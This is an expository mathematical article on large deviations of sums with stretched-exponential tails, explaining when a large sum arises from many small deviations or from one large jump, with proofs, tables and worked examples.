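# Sums with stretched-exponential tails: many small deviations or one large jump

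## Two ways for a sum to be unusually large

Large deviations theory studies how unlikely rare events are, and its oldest problem concerns sums. Let X₁, …, X_n be independent random variables with the same distribution, each with mean zero ("centred") and variance σ², and let S_n be their sum. By the central limit theorem, S_n is usually within a few multiples of σ√n of zero, and its fluctuations on that scale follow the bell curve. The large deviations question is how P(S_n ≥ x) behaves when x is much larger than √n.

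A sum of n terms can reach an unusually large value x in two ways. Either every term is higher than usual by about x/n, or one term is close to x and the others take ordinary values. For example, an insurer can have a ruinous year because claims were slightly high across all its policies, or because one refinery burned down. Similarly, when a reward signal adds up many imperfect scores, a very high total may reflect small errors in all of the scores or a huge error in one.

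Which of the two happens depends on how quickly large values of a single summand become improbable. For stretched-exponential distributions, small excesses come from many small deviations, and large excesses come from one large jump.

The surprisal of an event is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. An event of probability e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, has a surprisal of 10 nats. Surprisals are easier to work with here than probabilities because the surprisals of independent events add up.

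### Four kinds of tail

The tail of X is the probability P(X ≥ x) for large x. Four shapes cover most of what follows:

- A Gaussian tail falls roughly like exp(−x²/(2σ²)).
- An exponential tail falls like exp(−qx) for some positive q.
- A stretched-exponential tail satisfies log P(X ≥ x) ~ −q x^α, with q positive and α strictly between 0 and 1. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Some authors write "Weibull-like" or "semiexponential" for the same thing.
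- A power-law tail falls like x^(−p) for some positive p.

The running example is a stretched-exponential variable X, symmetric around zero, with P(|X| ≥ x) = exp(−√x), so α = 1/2 and q = 1. Squaring a standard exponential variable and choosing the sign by a coin toss produces a sample of X. The average of |X|^k is (2k)!, so the variance is 4! = 24 and the standard deviation is about 4.9.

The table compares this variable with three other symmetric variables of the same variance: a Gaussian, a two-sided exponential with P(|X| ≥ x) = exp(−x/√12), and a power law with P(|X| ≥ x) = (1 + x/√24)^(−3).

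| P(X ≥ x) at | Gaussian | Exponential | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| x = 25 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| x = 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x = 400 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At about one standard deviation, the Gaussian is the most likely of the four to exceed x. At 25 standard deviations, the stretched exponential is more likely to exceed x than the power law is, but beyond about x = 60 the power law is always the more likely of the two.

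*Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions of heavy-tailed, light-tailed and subexponential distributions. X is heavy-tailed if E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every s > 0, and light-tailed if it is finite for some s > 0. By this definition, the Gaussian and the exponential are light and the other two are heavy. A distribution is subexponential if P(S_n > x) ~ n P(X > x) as x grows with n held fixed. For large x, n P(X > x) is very nearly the probability that at least one of the n summands exceeds x, so for a subexponential distribution the sum exceeds x about as often as its largest summand does. The paper's examples of subexponential distributions are power laws, the lognormal distribution, and tails of the exact form exp(−c x^β) with β below 1.

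The definition of a stretched-exponential tail constrains only the logarithm of the probability. A tail that falls in steps can satisfy log P(X ≥ x) ~ −√x and still fail to be subexponential, because the probability halves over an arbitrarily short distance at each step. Results about the logarithms of probabilities still hold for such a tail, but results about the probabilities themselves need a smoother one.

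### Finite moments are not enough

The classical treatment of large deviations goes back to Harald Cramér in 1938. Prochno (2024), in *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis*, sets out the upper bound in a few lines. For any s > 0, the event S_n ≥ x is the same as the event e^(sS_n) ≥ e^(sx). Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a level by its mean divided by that level. Because the summands are independent, the mean of e^(sS_n) is a product of n equal factors, and so

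P(S_n ≥ x) ≤ e^(−sx) (E[e^(sX)])^n.

Setting x = an, where a is the average per summand, and minimizing the bound over s gives exp(−n I(a)), where I(a) is the largest value over s of as − log E[e^(sX)]. By Cramér's theorem, (1/n) log P(S_n ≥ an) tends to −I(a), so the bound has the right exponent. For standard Gaussian summands, I(a) = a²/2.

All this requires Cramér's condition, that the moment-generating function E[e^(sX)] is finite for s near zero. A stretched-exponential variable violates it even though all its moments are finite. In the running example, the fourth moment is 8! = 40,320, so the kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) is 70, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every s > 0, because its integrand contains the product of e^(sx) and e^(−√x), and sx exceeds √x once x passes 1/s². With s = 0.01, this happens at x = 10,000; beyond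 that point the product grows without limit and the integral diverges. A smaller s only moves this point further out.

Expanding E[e^(s|X|)] in moments gives a power series with terms s^k (2k)!/k!. Each term is finite, but the ratio of each term to the previous one grows without bound, so the series also diverges for every positive s.

Markov's inequality then gives an infinite bound for every s > 0 and the trivial bound P(S_n ≥ x) ≤ 1 at s = 0.

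A heavy tail causes trouble only on its own side. If losses are bounded below and have a stretched-exponential upper tail, unusually small sums still obey Cramér's theorem. Results for unusually large sums also require little of the lower tail. In *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables*, Brosset, Klein and colleagues (2021) assume only that some absolute moment slightly higher than the second is finite.

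Stretched-exponential distributions are heavy-tailed but have all moments finite, which places them between light-tailed distributions and power laws. This intermediate class also includes the lognormal, but it excludes power laws because their moments beyond the exponent p are infinite. Lehtomaa, in *Large deviations of means of heavy-tailed random variables with finite moments*, calls the class "relatively little understood" compared with the other two.

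### Why one jump beats two

Suppose that large summands add 100 to the sum in the running example. One summand of size 100 has a negative log-probability of √100 = 10 nats. Two summands of size 50 have a total of 2√50 = 14.1 nats, which makes that combination about 63 times rarer. Four of size 25 have a total of 20 nats. An uneven split into 90 and 10 has a total of 12.6 nats, so it is also less likely than a single summand of 100.

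For α below 1, a large total x is more likely to come from one summand than from several. To leading order, the negative log-probability that one summand reaches x is q x^α, which is concave, so each further unit of x adds less to it than the one before. If x is split equally among m summands, the negative log-probability becomes q m^(1−α) x^α, which rises with m. Unequal splits do not lower it either, because a concave function that is zero at zero is subadditive: its value at a + b is never more than its value at a plus its value at b.

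However, with n = 100 there are 4,950 pairs, about 50 times the number of single summands, which nearly makes up for the factor of 63. But the gap in log-probability grows with x, while the number of pairs stays fixed. At x = 10,000 the gap is 41 nats, and the factor of 50 offsets only 4 of them.

The argument does not depend on the exact form x^α. Lehtomaa works with the function R(x) = −log P(X > x) and proves that every heavy-tailed variable has a concave function, which he calls its natural scale, that approximates R from below. If the tail is irregular, R may be well above this approximation, and his upper and lower limits for the negative log-probability of a large sum then require different functions, though they agree for stretched-exponential tails.

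For α above 1 the inequality reverses. With α = 1.5 and q = 1, the negative log-probability is 1,000 nats for one summand of 100 and 707 for two of 50. Asmussen and colleagues treat tails of the form exp(−c x^β) with β greater than 1, keeping n fixed and letting x grow. All the summands are then near x/n, and the negative log-probability of the sum is c x^β/n^(β−1) to leading order. Setting β = 2 and c = 1/(2σ²) gives the Gaussian value x²/(2nσ²).

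So a tail can be considerably heavier than a Gaussian and still produce no single-jump regime, as happens for every α strictly between 1 and 2. At α = 1 neither way is favoured, since the exponent in the probability is the same for one summand of 100 as for two of 50. Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026) point out in *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* that exponential moments are finite again at α = 1, so Cramér's theorem applies and this case belongs with the light tails.

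### The cost of each route

Concavity makes one large jump more likely than several smaller ones, but it doesn't determine whether the sum needs a jump at all. If an excess of 100 is spread evenly over 100 summands, each has to supply only 1, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A shift of that size lies in the middle of the distribution, where the tail formula doesn't apply, so counting √1 = 1 nat for each summand would greatly overstate how unlikely the excess is.

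The two routes have these costs, to leading order:

- small shifts in all the summands (the collective regime): x²/(2nσ²)
- one large summand (the single-jump regime): q x^α

The first expression depends on the summands only through their variance, while the second depends only on their tail and not on n. Brosset and colleagues state both as limits for the negative log-probability of S_n ≥ x. The first applies when x is much larger than √n but much smaller than n^(1/(2−α)), and the second when x is much larger than n^(1/(2−α)). They write the tail exponent as 1 − ε, so the crossover scale becomes n^(1/(1+ε)).

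Probabilists have known this picture for more than half a century. In his two-part paper *Integral limit theorems taking into account large deviations* (1969), A. V. Nagaev studied the probability that a sum exceeds x, for x beyond √n, when the summands have a density close to exp(−|x|^(1−ε)). He found five ranges of x, each with its own exact asymptotic formula, but there are only two regimes and a transition between them at the coarser level of the logarithm of the probability. Brosset and colleagues credit a 1979 paper by S. V. Nagaev, a different person, with the extension to tails exp(−t^(1−ε) L(t)), where L is a slowly varying function such as a logarithm.

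In the running example with n = 100, the standard deviation of the sum is 49. For an excess of x = 100, the negative log-probability is 2.1 nats through many small deviations and 10 nats through a single jump, so small deviations are much more likely to be the explanation. For x = 1,000, the values are 208 and 32 nats, so a single jump is more likely. Doubling x multiplies the value for small deviations by four and the value for a single jump by only √2, so for any fixed n, a single jump becomes the more likely explanation once x is large enough.

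A single jump must also eventually become the likelier explanation when the average per summand stays fixed and n grows. Prochno gives a version of Cramér's theorem for stretched-exponential tails, in which the negative log-probability of S_n ≥ an for centred summands grows like q(an)^α, in proportion to n^α instead of n. For a = 1 and 100 summands, a collective deviation is likelier. With 10,000 summands, the negative log-probability is 208 nats for a collective deviation and 100 for a single jump, so the average is most likely to reach 1 through one summand near 10,000 while the other 9,999 very nearly cancel. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) observe in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* that under Cramér's condition no single summand becomes excessively large compared with the rest.

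## How many small deviations add up

In the collective regime, the tail probability has exponent x²/(2nσ²), the same as a Gaussian tail with variance nσ². The central limit theorem does not establish this throughout the regime, because it describes the sum only within a few multiples of σ√n. With α = 1/2, the regime extends to excesses of order n^(2/3), which is n^(1/6) times further out. At that distance, the theorem implies only that the probability tends to zero, not how fast.

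Brosset and colleagues obtain the rate by modifying Cramér's argument, which fails because very large values of X make E[e^(sX)] infinite. Many small deviations can add up without those values, so the proof can treat them separately.

### Cutting off the large values

The proof splits the event S_n ≥ x according to how many summands exceed the level c = x^(1−α). The main term is the probability that S_n ≥ x while every summand stays below c. For this term, Markov's inequality works again. For any s > 0,

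P(S_n ≥ x, all X_i < c) ≤ e^(−sx) (E[e^(sX); X < c])^n,

where the average on the right counts only values of X below c and is therefore finite.

The level c must be high enough that ordinary summands rarely reach it and low enough that sX stays bounded. The expected number of summands above c is roughly n exp(−q x^(α(1−α))), which tends to zero because x grows at least as fast as √n. The useful values of s are of order x/n, so sX is at most of order (x/n) · x^(1−α) = x^(2−α)/n. This is bounded as long as x is at most a constant multiple of n^(1/(2−α)), the crossover scale. In his original proofs, A. V. Nagaev cut at x itself, and Brosset and colleagues note that their argument needs only the lower cut.

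*Exact lower bounds on the exponential moments of Winsorized and truncated random variables* (2010) describes truncation as the standard remedy when a heavy tail makes E[e^(sX)] infinite. The paper describes Winsorizing, which lowers every value above c to c, as preferable in many settings. If only the variance of X is known, truncation can make E[e^(sX)] arbitrarily small, while Winsorizing keeps it above a positive bound. Here the distribution is fixed and values above c are extremely rare, so truncation does no harm.

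However, summands above the level c are extremely rare only when n is large. In the running example with n = 1,000 and x = 500, c is 22.4, and about four summands exceed it on average. With n = 10⁹ and x = 10⁶, c is 1,000, and the chance that at least one summand exceeds it is about 1 in 100,000.

### Tilting by x/n

Because sX is bounded above, a second-order expansion of the exponential is accurate:

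e^(sX) = 1 + sX + s²X²/2 + a remainder of order |sX|^(2+γ),

where γ is a small positive number for which X has a finite absolute moment of order 2 + γ. Averaging over values below c gives 1 + s²σ²/2 plus smaller terms. The linear term vanishes because X has mean zero, and the values above c contribute too little to matter. Taking logarithms and multiplying by n, the bound on log P becomes

−sx + ns²σ²/2.

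The best choice is s = x/(nσ²), which is indeed of order x/n, and it gives −x²/(2nσ²).

In the running example with n = 1,000 and x = 500, s is 1/48, and sX is 0.47 at the cut. The exponential of 0.47 is about 1.59 and the quadratic approximation is about 1.57, so the approximation is off by about 1% even at the largest allowed value of X.

So far this is only an upper bound on the probability. The matching lower bound comes from tilting, which gives each value y of a summand a new weight proportional to e^(sy). Cramér's *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018), an English translation of his 1938 paper, uses this device for light-tailed summands and credits a similar one to Fredrik Esscher in 1932. For truncated summands it works as follows:

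- The tilted summand has mean sσ² = x/n to leading order, and almost the same variance as before.
- The sum of n tilted summands therefore has mean x. An excess of x is typical under the new weights, and S_n lands between x and x + σ√n with a probability of about a third.
- To return to the original probabilities, multiply by e^(−sS_n) (E[e^(sX); X < c])^n. For S_n near x this factor is about exp(−x²/(2nσ²)).

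Because S_n spreads over a range of σ√n, the last exponent changes by at most sσ√n = x/(σ√n), which is negligible compared with x²/(2nσ²) when x is much larger than σ√n. Brosset and colleagues use the Gärtner–Ellis theorem for this step, which turns a limit for the logarithm of the generating function into a limit for the logarithm of the tail probability.

Some terms remain in which one or more summands do exceed c. Suppose m of them do, and that together they supply an amount u of the excess. The rest must supply x − u, at a cost of about (x − u)²/(2nσ²). With the scale chosen so that q = 1, the m large summands cost about u^α, plus a further amount proportional to m x^(α(1−α)) when m is at least 2. There are at most n^m ways to choose them, which saves at most m log n nats, and x^(α(1−α)) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. So the number of choices cannot compensate for the cost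 of extra large summands. Well below the crossover scale, x²/n is much smaller than x^α, and the cheapest value of u is zero. The terms with large summands then have a cost no lower than x²/(2nσ²) to leading order, which completes the proof of what Brosset and colleagues state as their Theorem 1:

(n/x²) log P(S_n ≥ x) → −1/(2σ²), for x much larger than √n and much smaller than n^(1/(2−α)).

### Why only the variance survives

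In the running example with n = 1,000 and x = 500, each summand's mean moves from 0 to 0.5, about a tenth of its standard deviation. The exponent in the probability is 500²/(2 × 1,000 × 24) = 5.2 nats, compared with √500 = 22.4 nats for one jump. Each summand's distribution changes only slightly, with a value of +10 becoming about 1.2 times as likely and a value of −10 about 0.8 times as likely. Each summand contributes about 0.005 nats to the exponent. This contribution equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its tilted distribution from its original one.

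Small deviations are most likely to produce a given total excess x when the summands share it equally. If summand i shifts its mean by a small amount d_i, the log-probability falls by the sum of d_i²/(2σ²), which is smallest for a given x when all the d_i are equal. This is because the reduction in log-probability is a convex function of the size of a small shift, unlike that of a jump. The largest summand in a collective deviation stays small compared with x.

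The cost depends on the summands only through σ² because s is small. The logarithm of a generating function has the expansion

log E[e^(sX)] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2 + κ₃s³/6 + κ₄s⁴/24 + …

The coefficients κ_j are the cumulants of X. The first is the mean, here zero, and the second is the variance. The third measures skewness, and for a centred variable the fourth is E[X⁴] − 3σ⁴. When s is of order x/n, n times the quadratic term has order x²/n, and n times the cubic term has order x³/n². The cubic term is thus smaller by a factor of order x/n, which tends to zero throughout the collective regime. The leading term of the negative log-probability is therefore the same, 5.2 nats, for a Gaussian, a two-sided exponential and the running example, which all have variance 24. *Large deviation results for triangular arrays of semiexponential random variables* (2020) generalizes the known deviation results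 for sums of semiexponential variables to triangular arrays, in which the distribution of the summands may change with n.

Cumulants give another way to prove the same result. The cumulants of independent variables add, so the standardized sum S_n/(σ√n) has j-th cumulant κ_j/(σ^j n^(j/2−1)). For every j above 2 this tends to zero, which is the value of the corresponding Gaussian cumulant. *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation* (Döring, Jansen and Schubert, 2021) surveys results that Lithuanian probabilists based on this observation. These results require the j-th cumulant of a standardized variable to be at most (j!)^(1+γ)/Δ^(j−2), where γ now denotes 1/α − 1 and Δ is a large number. This condition holds for some Δ exactly when E[exp(δ|X|^α)] is finite for some δ > 0, so it allows stretched-exponential tails on both sides. For a sum of n independent terms, Δ is proportional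 to √n, and the Gaussian estimate of the log-probability then holds for excesses much smaller than n^(1/(2−α)), the same range as in Theorem 1. The cumulant method needs more control of the lower tail than the truncation proof does, but it doesn't need independence, since it can start from any bound of this form on the cumulants of the sum.

### The Cramér series

Theorem 1 concerns the logarithm of the probability and allows errors that are large in absolute terms. For n = 1,000 and x = 500, the tail probability of the approximating Gaussian is 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and its negative logarithm is 7.4 nats. The leading term contributes 5.2 nats, and the factor in front of the exponential contributes the other 2.2. That factor's share of the total shrinks as x/√n grows, so it drops out of the limit. Calculating the probability itself requires this factor and may also require the higher cumulants.

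Cramér came to these corrections from insurance. As his translator Hugo Touchette recounts, he wanted to know how large an error an insurer makes by treating its total claims as normally distributed. His answer, for summands with a finite generating function, is that P(S_n ≥ x) equals the Gaussian tail probability multiplied by the exponential of a series, up to a factor that tends to 1. The series begins

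κ₃x³/(6σ⁶n²) + (σ²κ₄ − 3κ₃²)x⁴/(24σ¹⁰n³) + …

The first term is nκ₃s³/6, the cubic term of the expansion above, evaluated at s = x/(nσ²). The second comes from the quartic term and a small change in the best value of s. A positive κ₃ makes a large excess more likely than under the Gaussian approximation, and an equally large shortfall less likely.

The cubic term is negligible while x is much smaller than n^(2/3), or n^(1/6) in Cramér's standardized units. For stretched-exponential summands the collective regime ends at n^(1/(2−α)), which exceeds n^(2/3) only if α is above 1/2. If α is 1/2 or less, a single jump becomes the dominant cause of large sums before skewness can matter asymptotically, and P(S_n ≥ x) divided by the Gaussian tail probability tends to 1 throughout the collective regime. Döring and colleagues derive the same cutoff, α = 1/2, from their bound on the cumulants.

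The term in x^j has order x^j/n^(j−1), so it matters once x reaches n^(1−1/j). This point lies inside the collective regime only if α exceeds (j−2)/(j−1), which means α > 2/3 for the quartic term and α > 3/4 for the quintic term. As α approaches 1, more terms of the series are needed.

For symmetric summands, κ₃ is zero and the first correction is κ₄x⁴/(24σ⁸n³). The fourth cumulant of the running example is 40,320 − 3 × 24² = 38,592, compared with 1,728 for a two-sided exponential of the same variance. The table gives the leading term of the negative log-probability for n = 1,000 and how much the first correction lowers it, in nats.

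| x | Shift per summand | Leading cost | Correction, two-sided exponential | Correction, running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.014 | 0.30 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 11.7 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 4.8 |

At x = 500 the correction makes the excess about 1.35 times as likely. At x = 1,000 it cancels almost a quarter of the leading Gaussian term in the negative log-probability. For α = 1/2 this fraction vanishes in the limit, but slowly. When x is a fixed multiple of n^(2/3), the fraction falls like n^(−1/3), so n must grow a thousandfold to reduce it tenfold. With a few thousand summands, the Gaussian term alone noticeably overstates how unlikely a large collective excess is.

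Skewness has a stronger effect. Take the absolute value of the running example and subtract its mean of 2, as a model of insurance claims, which cannot be negative before centering. The variance is then 20 and the third cumulant κ₃ is 592. For n = 1,000 and x = 500, the leading term of the negative log-probability is 6.25 nats, and the cubic term reduces the total by 1.5 nats.

### A series that diverges

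The series converges for small x/n when Cramér's condition holds, but generally not for stretched-exponential summands, because their cumulants grow too fast. The expansion of nE[e^(sX)] in powers of s shows the problem. With n = 1,000 and s = 1/48, the running example gives a quadratic term of 5.2, a quartic term of 0.32 and a sixth-order term of 0.05. The terms shrink to 0.009 at order 12, then grow to more than 100 at order 30.

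The first few terms of the series still give useful corrections, but the whole series can't be summed. Theorems for heavy tails therefore use only an initial segment, whose length depends on α.

Even an initial segment of the Cramér series requires enough finite moments in both tails. Mogul'skii (2009), in *Integral and integro-local theorems for the sums of random variables with semiexponential distribution*, assumes only a finite variance for the lower tail, so the third cumulant may not exist and he has to replace the segment with another quantity. The leading term in the exponent involves only σ², so it stays the same.

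### An exact local formula

Ercolani, Jansen and Ueltschi (2015), in *Singularity Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Random Variables*, give a formula for the probability that the sum takes one particular value. Their summands are positive integers with mean μ, and in the stretched-exponential case P(X = k) = C exp(−k^α) for a constant C. Let x be the excess over μn. Their Theorem 2.9 states that

P(S_n = μn + x) ~ (2πnσ²)^(−1/2) exp(−x²/(2nσ²) + (x³/n²)[λ₀ + λ₁(x/n) + … + λ_(r−1)(x/n)^(r−1)]).

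The λ_j are the coefficients of the Cramér series, starting with λ₀ = κ₃/(6σ⁶), and r must be large enough that n(x/n)^r tends to zero. The sign ~ applies here to the probability itself, so the formula determines the factor in front of the exponential, which Theorem 1 does not determine. The general theorem stops somewhat short of the crossover, but an extension for stretched exponentials reaches c times the crossover for any fixed c < 1.

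Their proof starts from the generating function G(z), the sum of P(X = k)z^k. The probability that S_n equals m is the coefficient of z^m in G(z)^n, which Cauchy's formula expresses as an integral around a circle in the complex plane. For light tails, the standard method is to choose the radius at which the tilted mean equals m/n. When m/n exceeds μ, that radius must be greater than 1, but the series for G diverges there if the tail is heavy. This is the same obstacle as the infinite E[e^(sX)], with z = e^s.

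Instead of truncating the summands, Ercolani and colleagues extend G to the whole complex plane except a slit along the real axis from 1 to infinity. They can do this because the weights exp(−k^α) also make sense for complex k. They can then enlarge the circle to radius e^η, with η close to x/(nσ²), the same tilt as before, provided that the path also runs along both sides of the slit. The large circle contributes the Gaussian factor and its Cramér corrections, and the two pieces along the slit contribute the probability of a single jump.

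Just above the slit, at z = e^t with t small and positive, the imaginary part of the extended G vanishes faster than any power of t as t → 0. For α = 1/2, it is proportional to t^(−3/2) exp(−1/(4t)). The cumulant series, truncated at any chosen order, therefore approximates the real part of log G to that order in t, even though the full series diverges.

The analytic method gives the exact probability and both routes from one integral, but it requires integer summands whose weights extend smoothly to complex arguments. This rules out a tail that falls in irregular steps. The truncation proof works for such a tail. For sums that need not be integers, Borovkov and Mogul'skii (2006), in *Integro-local and integral theorems for sums of random variables with semiexponential distributions*, study both the probability that S_n falls in a short interval and the probability that it exceeds x.

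## How one large summand carries the excess

Above the crossover scale, one large jump is cheaper than a small shift in every summand. The cost of the jump then determines the probability to leading order, as Theorem 2 of Brosset and colleagues states:

log P(S_n ≥ x) ~ −q x^α, for x much larger than n^(1/(2−α)).

Its proof needs a lower and an upper bound on the probability, and both are short.

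### The lower bound

The sum reaches x if the first summand is at least x and the other n − 1 add up to at least zero. These two events are independent, so

P(S_n ≥ x) ≥ P(X ≥ x) · P(S_(n−1) ≥ 0).

By the central limit theorem, the last factor tends to 1/2, which adds only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the negative log-probability of the excess. That negative log-probability is therefore at most about q x^α.

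This bound holds at every scale, but it is very weak below the crossover. In the running example with n = 100 and x = 100, it gives a probability of about 1 in 90,000, while the true value is about 1 in 50.

### The upper bound

For the upper bound, Brosset and colleagues split the event S_n ≥ x according to whether the largest summand reaches x. The case where it does has probability at most n P(X ≥ x), because any of the n summands could be the large one. The factor n adds only log n to the logarithm of this bound, which is negligible compared with x^α.

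It remains to bound the probability that the sum reaches x although every summand is below x. Markov's inequality gives

P(S_n ≥ x, all X_i < x) ≤ e^(−sx) (E[e^(sX); X < x])^n.

In the collective regime the best s was x/(nσ²). Here the proof uses s = q′x^(α−1), with q′ slightly below q, so that e^(−sx) equals exp(−q′x^α). This is almost the bound required, provided that the n-th power does not spoil it. To check this, divide the values of X at x^(1−α), the same level as in the truncation argument:

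- For values below x^(1−α), the product sX is at most q′. A second-order expansion of the exponential is then accurate enough, and these values contribute at most 1 plus a constant multiple of s².
- For a value y between x^(1−α) and x, the exponential e^(sy) may be huge, but the tail probability is small enough to compensate. Their product is about exp(sy − q″y^α), for some q″ between q′ and q. The exponent is a convex function of y, because y^α is concave, so it is largest at one of the two ends of the range. At the lower end it is q′ − q″x^(α(1−α)), and at the upper end it is −(q″ − q′)x^α. Both are so negative that these values contribute much less than s².

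The logarithm of the n-th power is therefore at most a constant multiple of ns², which is of order n x^(2α−2). Dividing by x^α gives n/x^(2−α), which tends to zero exactly when x is much larger than the crossover scale. Letting q′ approach q completes the proof.

In the running example with n = 10⁶ and x = 10⁷, the negative log-probability of one jump is 3,162 nats. The lower bound and n P(X ≥ x) differ by a factor of 2n, or 14.5 nats, less than half a percent of that figure.

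### From logarithms to probabilities

An error of 14.5 nats is small in a cost of 3,162, but it is a factor of two million in the probability. A stronger claim is that the ratio itself converges:

P(S_n ≥ x) ~ n P(X ≥ x).

This holds for a smooth stretched-exponential tail when x is much larger than the sharp jump threshold, n^(1/(2−2α)). This threshold lies above the crossover scale for every α between 0 and 1, and the gap widens quickly as α grows.

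| α | Crossover scale | Sharp jump threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | n^(4/7) | n^(2/3) |
| 1/2 | n^(2/3) | n |
| 2/3 | n^(3/4) | n^(3/2) |
| 3/4 | n^(4/5) | n² |
| 9/10 | n^(10/11) | n⁵ |

Between the two scales one summand still carries nearly all of the excess, but the others contribute enough to change the probability. Suppose that the large summand has size y and the rest supply x − y by small shifts. Ercolani and colleagues find the most likely split by minimizing the total cost

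q y^α + (x − y)²/(2nσ²).

At the minimum, reducing the jump by one unit saves exactly as much as the other summands pay to replace that unit. This means that qαy^(α−1) = (x − y)/(nσ²). Since y is close to x, the other summands supply about

x − y ≈ nσ²qα x^(α−1).

The shorter jump saves about qαx^(α−1) nats per unit, or nσ²q²α²x^(2α−2) nats in total. The collective shift costs half of that, because its cost is quadratic. The other half is a net saving, so the true probability exceeds n P(X ≥ x) by a factor whose leading form is

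exp(nσ²q²α²x^(2α−2)/2).

The exponent tends to zero only when x is much larger than n^(1/(2−2α)), which is where the threshold comes from.

The table gives these quantities for the running example with n = 10⁹. The standard deviation of the sum is about 155,000, and the probabilities of the two routes have the same exponent at an excess of about 1.3 × 10⁷.

| Excess x | Cost of one jump (nats) | Supplied by the other summands | In standard deviations of the sum | Factor over n P(X ≥ x) |
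|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10,000 | 1,200,000 | 7.7 | about 10¹³ |
| 10⁹ | 31,623 | 379,000 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 120,000 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| 10¹¹ | 316,228 | 38,000 | 0.24 | 1.03 |

At x = 10⁸, the other summands supply only 1.2% of the excess, and their contribution lowers the negative log-probability by 0.3%. The formula n P(X ≥ x) ignores this contribution and is therefore too small by thirteen orders of magnitude.

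For α = 1/2, the sharp jump threshold is of order n, so an excess of x = n stays at the threshold as n grows. In the running example, the exponent is 24/8 = 3 for every n, and the factor tends to e³, or about 20. It approaches this limit from above. With the next corrections included, it is about 26 for n = 10,000 and 20.5 for n = 1,000,000. The comparison does not apply with fewer than about 2,300 summands, because many small deviations are then the more likely way to reach x = n.

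The factor by which P(S_n ≥ x) exceeds n P(X ≥ x) also limits how often the largest summand reaches x on its own. The probability that S_n ≥ x and some summand is at least x is at most n P(X ≥ x). If the factor is 20, then in at least 95% of the cases where the sum reaches x, no single summand does. Instead, one summand comes close to x and the others make up the difference.

For α = 3/4 the sharp threshold is n², far larger than any excess proportional to n. Take a symmetric variable with P(|X| ≥ x) = exp(−x^(3/4)), whose variance is about 4. For a million summands and an excess of x = n, one jump of size x has a negative log-probability of about 31,600 nats, and contributions from the other summands lower this by more than 1,100. This reduction grows like √n at x = n, so n P(X ≥ x) becomes less accurate as n increases. Even at x = n² = 10¹², the true probability is about three times n P(X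 ≥ x).

### Insensitivity

The same factor follows from averaging over the sum of the ordinary summands. If they add up to S, the large one has to reach only x − S. Hence P(S_n ≥ x) is about n times the average of P(X ≥ x − S), where S is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ√n. Near x, the tail falls by a factor of e over a distance of

ℓ = x^(1−α)/(qα).

So P(X ≥ x − S) is about P(X ≥ x) e^(S/ℓ), and the average of e^(S/ℓ) for a Gaussian S is exp(nσ²/(2ℓ²)), the factor found above. Positive and negative values of S are equally likely, but their effects do not cancel, because lowering the required jump by 2ℓ multiplies its probability by e² ≈ 7.4, while raising it by 2ℓ can at most reduce that probability to zero.

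When ℓ is much longer than σ√n, fluctuations of the other summands hardly change the probability of the required jump. Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2007), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, call this property insensitivity. For summands with finite variance, their definition requires that

P(X > x − t)/P(X > x) → 1

uniformly for all t between 0 and √n and all x above some level I_n. In the running example ℓ = 2√x. At x = n, moving back by one standard deviation of the sum multiplies the tail probability by about 11.6. At x = 100n this ratio falls to 1.28, and at x = 10,000n to 1.02.

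An exponential tail is never insensitive in this sense, because its ℓ is constant while σ√n grows with n. For a power law x^(−p), ℓ is x/p, so any x much larger than √n suffices.

Insensitivity alone does not make n P(X ≥ x) accurate. Many small deviations must also be an unlikely way to reach x, which requires x to be above another level, J_n. For centred summands with variance 1, Denisov and colleagues give a heuristic for this level:

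J_n² ~ −2n log[n P(X > J_n)].

Dividing this equation by 2n equates the exponents for the two routes, up to a log n term. For stretched exponentials, J_n is therefore of the order of the crossover scale. The paper's main theorem gives P(S_n > x) ~ n P(X > x) for x above I_n + J_n, a threshold of the same order as the larger of I_n and J_n. The paper applies the theorem to several kinds of tail.

| Tail | Small deviations become unlikely at about | Insensitivity needs x much larger than |
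|---|---|---|
| Power law with finite variance | √(n log n) | √n |
| exp(−c(log x)^β), β > 1 | √(n (log n)^β) | √n (log n)^(β−1) |
| exp(−q x^α), 0 < α < 1 | n^(1/(2−α)) | n^(1/(2−2α)) |

For power laws, small deviations determine how large the excess x must be for n P(X > x) to be accurate, and this happens almost as soon as one large jump becomes the more likely explanation. For stretched exponentials, the limit comes from insensitivity instead, and there is a wide range of excesses where a jump is already the more likely explanation but n P(X > x) is not yet accurate. In the middle row, the change happens at β = 2, the lognormal case.

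The proof splits the event by how many summands exceed a suitably chosen level. The terms with two or more such summands are negligible, and so is the term with none when x is above J_n. In the term with exactly one, the other summands have a sum of order √n, and the tail is insensitive to a shift of that size. In the stretched-exponential case, the theorem covers tails of the form p(x)e^(−R(x)), where R grows roughly like a power of x with exponent below 1 and p varies slowly enough. It requires x/R(x) to be much larger than √n. For R(x) = q x^α, this means that x is much larger than n^(1/(2−2α)).

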